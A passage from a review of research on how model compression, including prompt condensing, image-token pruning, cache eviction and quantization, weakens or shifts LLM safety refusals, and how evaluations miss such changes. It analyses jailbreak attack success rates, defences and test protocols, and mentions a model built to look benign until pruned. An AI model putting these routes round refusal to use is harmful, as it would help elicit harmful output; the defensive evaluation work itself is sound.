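Refusal fell in all twelve comparisons, though the size of the drop varied widely. The prompts had no added jailbreak wording, so compression alone weakened refusal. The models refused almost no benign prompts, with or without compression.

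Nguyen and Lin don't report a compression ratio. But an encoder with a fixed number of output vectors produces as many for a one-sentence request as for a long document, so ICAE may not have shortened these prompts. The drop in refusal with ICAE is therefore probably due more to the change of format than to the amount of input removed.

They attribute the drop to how the encoders are trained. An encoder learns to produce vectors from which the original text can be reconstructed, but its training doesn't reward preserving the features that trigger refusal. However, they didn't measure how well the encoders preserved these requests, so some answers may have been harmless responses to a garbled question. The ARC results are further complicated because the available encoders were made for base models, and Nguyen and Lin had to fine-tune them before using them with chat models.

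To look for the missing signal, they trained a classifier at each layer to predict refusal from the representation of the last prompt token, using uncompressed prompts. Harmful prompts that the models refused had positive scores along the resulting direction. When ICAE compressed the same prompts, the scores became negative and resembled those of prompts the models had answered. This fits the explanation, but we would also expect lower scores whenever a model refuses less, whatever the cause.

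Their remedy, Memory Steering, changes the condensed vectors before the model reads them:

1. Condense each training prompt twice, once as it is and once with a note that it violates the safety guidelines.
2. For each vector position k, take the average difference Δ(k) between the two versions.
3. Train a small classifier, called a gate, to estimate the probability p(k) that a vector encodes unsafe intent.
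4. During inference, add α · p(k) · Δ(k) to each vector, where α sets the strength.

At the highest strength tested, Mistral 7B v0.2 refused 57.5% of HarmBench prompts, the same as without compression, and 81.2% of AdvBench prompts, up from 62.7%. Llama 2 refused 97.5% of HarmBench prompts and 100% of AdvBench prompts. The gate kept refusals of benign prompts near zero. Without it, the models refused many of them, especially Llama 2. Gemma rated steered answers to benign prompts at least as good as unsteered ones in 80 to 88% of comparisons.

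The experiment shows that the models can still refuse when they read condensed vectors. It doesn't prove that compression removed this signal, since a hint that a request breaks the rules would probably make an uncompressed model refuse more too. Memory Steering also needs a fixed number of vectors, so it doesn't work with the ARC-Encoder.

### Image tokens and opposite results

Two studies disagree about how pruning image tokens affects refusal. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that it makes jailbreaks more successful (*Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*), while Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that it can make models refuse more (*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*).

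| | Wang and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
| Pruning | Six published methods that rank tokens | Their own method, at a layer chosen for each test |
| Image tokens kept | 25% | 25% or 50% |
| Attacks | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, JailBreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench, SafeBench, HADES |
| Measure | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
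| Average result | Rises from 54% to 60–63% | Rises from 20% to 34% in Qwen, from 15% to 24% in LLaVA |

The attacks overlap more than their names suggest, because SafeBench uses images made by the FigStep method.

Wang and colleagues blame the loss of background patches. Ordinarily, these patches absorb some of the attention that would otherwise go to the harmful part of the picture. With S for the sum of the exponentiated attention values of the harmful patches, and N for that of the others, the harmful patches receive this share of the attention to the image:

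ρ = S / (S + N)

If S is 2 and N is 6, the share is 25%. Keeping all the harmful patches but reducing N to 1 raises the share to 67%. Random pruning shrinks S and N in the same proportion, so the share should stay about the same. In the experiment, randomly dropping 75% of the tokens left the attack success rate almost unchanged, at 52.7%.

More direct evidence comes from varying how sharply attention concentrates on the patches kept by TRIM, one of the methods. The attack success rate rose from 58% to 65% as attention became more concentrated. Comparisons between the six methods fit this pattern less well. FasterVLM had the highest attack success rate, but its attention was the second most evenly spread.

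In another test, removing the foreground lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 50.0%, and removing the background raised it to 65.9%. But the attack success rate and the accuracy on science questions after background removal both match TRIM's to two decimals. This suggests that the test used TRIM to remove the background, in which case the background result adds no independent evidence.

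Their remedy, Safety-Aware Pruning, replaces the lowest-ranked tenth of the kept tokens with randomly chosen dropped ones. It then finds ten kept tokens that receive much attention and differ from the model's representation of a safety instruction, and shifts 60% of their attention to the restored tokens. With TRIM, average attack success fell from 62.3% to 50.2%, while the average score on four general tests fell only from 63.8 to 63.5. Most of the benefit came from shifting attention. On MM-SafetyBench, restoring tokens alone lowered TRIM's attack success from 65.9% to 63.9%, whereas shifting attention alone lowered it to 53.6%.

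Two other models in the study, LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini, condense the image into a few learned tokens. Both were safer than the original LLaVA, with attack success rates of 46.8% for LLaVA-MQT and 32.0% for LLaVA-Mini. Wang and colleagues credit the condensing, which mixes harmful and harmless content. But both models also had their own training, which could have changed how often they refuse.

Gu and colleagues suspect that image tokens poorly aligned with the model's text representations act as unfamiliar input and disrupt its safety training. To find such tokens, they score each image token by the highest attention it receives from any token in the second half of the text, then drop the lowest-scoring ones. Their reasoning is different, but they too rank image tokens by attention from the text.

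The method of Gu and colleagues also reduced some hallucinations. The share of Qwen's image captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 23.4% to 15.4%. Captions are weak evidence, though, because visual tokens withdrawal lowered the share further, to 14.6%, while cutting Qwen's accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, from 59.7% to 43.5%. Gu and colleagues' method raised Qwen's HallusionBench accuracy slightly, to 60.5%, and lowered LLaVA-OneVision's slightly, from 52.7% to 51.7%.

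### What could explain the conflict

The difference in scoring can't easily explain why the studies disagree. If pruning makes an image unreadable and the model gives a harmless, irrelevant answer, Wang and colleagues would count a failed attack, which makes pruning look safer. Gu and colleagues would usually count a missing refusal, which makes pruning look more dangerous. Each study found the opposite. Phrase matching could count an apology for being unable to read the image as a refusal, but Gu and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini score the answers and told it not to count misunderstandings as refusals. By that measure, Qwen's average refusal rate still rose from 40% to 50%.

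Tuning explains part of the conflict. Gu and colleagues used 30% of each benchmark to find the layer and share of tokens that worked best, then tested on the rest. When they used layer 14 for every test, Qwen's refusal rate still rose from 19.0% to 30.5% on SafeBench, but only from 33.7% to 35.6% on MM-SafetyBench. They also tested four published compression methods without this tuning, which left Qwen's average refusal rate between 19.8% and 22.7%, close to the original 20.4%. For ordinary pruning, then, the studies disagree less than their titles suggest, since one found moderate harm and the other found little change on average.

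That average combines very different results across attacks. With FastV, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 19% to 0% on SafeBench but rose from 8% to 30% on HADES, whose images combine text with harmful pictures. FastV normally prunes after layer 2. When Gu and colleagues moved the pruning into layers 13 to 17, Qwen refused 29.5% of SafeBench prompts. The model may have to read the text in an image before it can recognize the request as harmful, and Qwen2.5-VL uses image tokens until almost the last layer when it reads text. Pruning too early may therefore leave it able to follow the request without enough information to refuse it.

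The methods that Wang and colleagues tested may do harm for the same reason. TRIM cut the model's operations to about a quarter, from 8.79 trillion to 2.22 trillion, which is possible only if it removes the tokens before the language model or very near its start. However, early pruning doesn't always weaken refusal. When Gu and colleagues kept 25% of LLaVA-OneVision's image tokens after layer 4, its refusal rate on SafeBench rose from 16% to 30%.

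The two explanations also lead to opposite predictions about the same tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, dropping patches that get little attention makes the harmful ones dominate. Gu and colleagues found that dropping the tokens that got the least attention from the text raised refusal, while dropping those that got the most lowered it. The background explanation fits FigStep images especially poorly. They show text on a plain white background, with no harmless scene to dilute it, yet TRIM raised the attack success rate on them from 51.6% to 62.2%.

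The two studies tested different models, and the only pruning method they share is random selection. Pruning may affect LLaVA-1.5 differently from the two newer models. Running TRIM on Qwen2.5-VL and Gu and colleagues' method on LLaVA-1.5, with the same judge, would show whether the model or the choice of tokens determines the direction of the effect. The test should also include benign prompts that sound dangerous, because neither study measured over-refusal on them.

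## Why evaluations miss these changes

A pruned model can match the original's average score on a test while answering many of the questions differently. Evaluations can also miss changes when the judge is unreliable, the prompts are too short, or the test setup differs from the one users get.

### Flips that cancel out

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the term "flip" for an answer that changes between correct and incorrect after compression. If compression breaks some of n answers and repairs others, then

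change in accuracy = (repaired − broken) / n

flip rate = (repaired + broken) / n

When Dutta and colleagues quantized a model in six ways, average accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. They also removed the last layers of Llama 2 13B, following Gromov and colleagues. MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, while the flip rate rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that the removed layers had no influence on the answers.

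A damaged model gains nearly as many right answers as it loses because its wrong answers change more easily. They tend to have a smaller margin, which is the difference in probability between the model's best and second-best options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. After 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If a model with these rates had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. A third of the 53 would become correct by chance, but Dutta and colleagues found that the share is usually higher. If it is half, the model gains 26 right answers, and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

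*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) looked for flips in public records of 1,707 evaluations, each comparing a quantized model with its original on one task. The median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of the evaluations, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but answers had still flipped in 128 of them. The median flip rate among all 145 was 7.2%.

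The most extreme case was a 7-billion-parameter model on 198 questions from one MMLU subject. Quantization broke 34 answers and repaired 34:

change in accuracy = (34 − 34) / 198 = 0

flip rate = (34 + 34) / 198 = 34%

A model card could truthfully report no change in accuracy even though a third of the answers had flipped. Singh warns that small tests are more likely to produce equal accuracy by chance, and that this case is far from typical because it involved an older model quantized by a community member.

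A refusal rate can also stay the same when individual responses flip, for example if a pruned model complies with 20 harmful requests that the original refused and refuses 20 others that the original answered. A balanced score hides even more, as it did when a pruned Qwen model began to comply with half of the unsafe prompts.

Flips aren't harmful in themselves, and Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely resembles the intended use. But differences can show up on other tasks. An 8-bit version of Llama 2 70B stayed within 1% of the original's MMLU accuracy, yet its GPT-4-judged score for written conversation fell from 7.43 to 7.06 out of 10.

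### From divergence to changed decisions

Flips require questions with right and wrong answers. On any text, researchers can instead compare the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. With p for the intact model and q for the compressed one, two common measures at a single position are

KL divergence = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

total variation = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

summed over the vocabulary v. KL divergence is also what distillation minimizes. The table shows both measures for an invented distribution in which compression moves probability from token A to token B.

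| | Token A | Token B | All others | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Small shift | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.0034 | 0.04 |
| Twice that shift | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.0135 | 0.08 |

Doubling the shift doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence. Whether the top token changes depends on the gap between A and B, which moves in proportion to the shift. The share of positions where the top token changes should therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) confirmed this on 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included quantization, weight pruning and layer removal, but not token pruning or eviction. A change in the top token counts here whether or not either token is right.

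Averaging KL divergence over different texts makes it misleading. Suppose two texts have 100 positions each. In the first, every position has a divergence of 0.01. In the second, one position has a divergence of 1 and the rest have 0. Both averages are 0.01, but the average square root of the divergence is 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second, so we would expect many more changed tokens in the first. Math solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain. For the same model, the number of changed tokens corresponding to a given KL divergence varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between types of text.

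Total variation avoids this problem. The ratio of flips to total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the altered models, so a total variation of 0.08 means about 8% of the top tokens changed. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models across different original models and texts. Ranking by KL divergence placed the one with more flips closer to its original in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation. When the original model and text were the same, both measures almost always gave the right order.

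Neither KL divergence nor flip rate measures how a changed token affects accuracy. Two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33 points of accuracy and the other gained 5. Both measures also use fixed text, so they leave out how one changed token affects everything the model writes after it.

### When judges disagree

The result of a refusal evaluation can depend on how researchers classify the answers. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, a study of soft refusals, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each preceded by safety instructions and 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. The model answered every request twice, once with the full cache and once after eviction left only the first four tokens and the most recent 30%. Several judges then scored the same answers.

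| Measure | Full cache | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, by key phrases | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals, by the HarmBench classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals, by a second language model | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on 100 MMLU math questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A person then labeled 56 answers on which the phrase list and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. Most were soft refusals, in which the model gave no harmful help but used none of the standard phrases. A second person labeled 30 of the answers and agreed with the first on 28.

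The drop in the phrase-based rate was therefore mostly a false alarm. A provider who relied on the phrase list would have concluded that eviction had seriously damaged the model's safety. But people labeled only the answers where the two judges disagreed, so the study could have missed errors that both judges made. The unchanged math score is also weak evidence that the model's abilities were intact, since the model may have answered a different set of 50 questions correctly.

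The effect depended heavily on the setup. It disappeared with SnapKV, which selects entries by attention, and almost disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 4-bit weights. In a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, the phrase-based rate fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's stayed at 100%. Losing the safety instructions can't be the main cause, because the drop was slightly larger (20 points) when the prompts contained no such instructions.

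On 200 prompts from the official HarmBench set, the refusal rate measured by the classifier also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%. Eviction probably did make the model comply with more harmful requests here, so the same compressed model can show a real loss on one set of prompts and a false alarm on another.

This kind of disagreement also occurs outside eviction. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, checked about 91,000 answers to harmful prompts for refusal phrases and compared the results with Llama Guard's verdicts. The two methods disagreed on about 11% of the answers, and in 92% of those cases Llama Guard classified the answer as safe although it contained no refusal phrase. Some of these answers may have been soft refusals and others nonsense, so the study also measured each answer's perplexity under the original model to check that it was coherent. That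 check would be especially useful for pruned models, which are more likely to write nonsense.

### Changes that fall unevenly

Averages over people and topics can hide changes, just as averages over questions can. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) used ShortGPT to remove about 15% of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the pruned model on WinoBias, which measures how often a model prefers a gender stereotype. The preference rose by about 7 points on the examples about men and fell by about 9 on those about women. If the groups were the same size, the average would fall by only about 1 point.

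The shifts for individual groups can look much larger but are often uncertain. After ShortGPT removed 10% of the layers from Qwen3-8B, stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome became 37.5 points more common, while the overall rate fell by 1.2 points. The 95% interval for that group runs from −17 to +74 points, so the model's answers about it may not have become more stereotyped. Wu and colleagues also picked out the groups with the largest shifts, and among many small groups, some are likely to show large shifts by chance.

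Pruning can also affect some facts more than others. The researchers divided factual questions from the PopQA dataset by how well known their subjects are. Pruned models still did best on well-known facts, but they lost a larger share of their correct answers on those than on obscure facts. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since a pruned model can still guess the answer to an obscure question from the type of answer it calls for. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

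Even mild compression, such as removing 5% of the layers, made 22 to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers wrong. Under mild to moderate compression, the models' median confidence in newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6, so low confidence wouldn't reliably warn users about them.

Pruning also hurts performance more in some languages than in others. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, the depth-pruned Minitron kept 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's score on the English MMLU but only 76% on a version in 14 languages. Anyone who checked only the English score would conclude that the model had lost almost no knowledge.

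They also asked whether models that keep more of their general performance keep more of their safety. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation between the two was −0.04, which gives no reason to infer safety from accuracy. The safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal, which can change in opposite directions. General performance had a correlation of 0.36 with fairness and 0.33 with privacy. Neither is statistically significant, but with only 17 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate link to fairness or privacy remains possible.

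Instructions within one prompt can also suffer unequally, as when eviction removes most of a rule against disclosure but keeps the text it protects.

### Short prompts

Many refusal tests use requests of one or two sentences, which may be too short to trigger cache eviction. If a server keeps up to 2,048 entries per head, a 50-token request and a 300-token answer fit easily, so the software evicts nothing and the test measures the intact model. The same server may evict most of the cache when a user adds a long report.

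Policies that keep a fixed share of the entries do evict some from short prompts, but the effect can still depend on length. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with different amounts of filler:

| Filler | Drop in refusals, by key phrases | Drop in refusals, by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 points | −0.5 points |
| 512 tokens | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 2,048 tokens | 17.5 points | −0.5 points |

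They explain that long prompts put more pressure on the early tokens. But the cache kept about 30% of the entries in every case, so the share evicted can't explain the difference. The number of evicted entries, or their content, may matter more. Mainly the wording of refusals changed, so the experiment shows that tests with short prompts can miss an effect of eviction, but not that they miss harmful answers. The filler was also repeated text, which is easier to do without than a real document.

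### The tested model and the served model

Safety test results apply to a deployed model only if it runs with the same weights, number format, eviction policy and system prompt as the tested model. Small differences can change the results. When Chen and colleagues stored the same Qwen model's weights in 4 bits, the drop in phrase-based refusals shrank from 17.5 to 11.5 points.

Software can affect evaluation results as much as the model does. Felicio simulated most kinds of compression but ran some with the kernels that real systems use. With an 8-bit floating-point format, 10 of 12 runs produced invalid numbers, a failure that a simulation could easily miss. The scoring program can also change a result. In Singh's experiments, a different rule for extracting the final answer from the same output raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23% to 57%.

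Published claims rarely contain enough detail to settle such questions. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, taken from method papers, official model cards and the documentation of inference software. None specified in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Ten gave no number in the claim itself, and none included the individual answers on the tasks it relied on. The audit covers benchmark performance, so it doesn't show how often providers repeat their refusal tests after compressing a model.

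Relying on tests of the unpruned version is also risky because someone can build a model that looks benign until a user prunes it, as *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows.

### A test protocol and its cost

The following protocol addresses each of these problems.

| Problem | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flips cancel out | Give both models the same prompts and count broken and repaired answers, with separate refusal rates for unsafe and benign prompts | Answers from the intact model too |
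| Judges disagree | Score every answer with a phrase list and a classifier, and have people label the disagreements and a sample of the rest | Labeling time |
| Changes are uneven | Report results for each topic, language and group | A large enough sample for each |
| Prompts are too short | Add prompts and answers as long as those in real use | More computation |
| The served model differs | Run the tests through the serving software with the final settings | A new round after every change |

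A test needs more prompts to rule out smaller changes. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. In the 4-bit Qwen test, the classifier's refusal rate fell from 99.5% to 97.0%, with a p-value of 0.0625. That p-value implies that five answers changed, all toward compliance.

Singh recommends choosing a margin m in advance and testing whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. If the true difference is zero, a test with an 80% chance of success needs about

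n = 6.18 · (flip rate) / m²

prompts. At the median flip rate for MMLU, 14%, a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

The same formula works for refusals, since each answer either is or isn't a refusal. At a flip rate of 10%, a margin of 2 points requires 1,546 prompts and a margin of 5 points requires 248. With 100 prompts of each kind, as in the tests by Dhoka and colleagues, the smallest usable margin would be about 8 points. A provider who wants separate results for ten groups could accept a 5-point margin for each and use 2,480 prompts in total.

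A 2-point margin on both unsafe and benign prompts requires 6,184 answers from the two models combined. If the judges disagree on 11% of them, people have to label about 680, plus perhaps 200 others to catch mistakes the judges share. At a minute each, the labeling takes about 15 hours.

Long prompts add the most computation. With 32,000 tokens of context, the models process about 198 million tokens, 44 times as many as in the longest healing run by Dhoka and colleagues. Processing a token takes less computation than training on it, but for someone pruning a small model on a laptop, the full test would probably still take more computation than the healing. It is a minor expense for a company with NVIDIA's budget, since 198 million tokens are about 0.2% of what NVIDIA used to distill Minitron. When the two versions differ only in their cache, they can share one prefill, as in the soft-refusal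 study, which halves the number of tokens to process.
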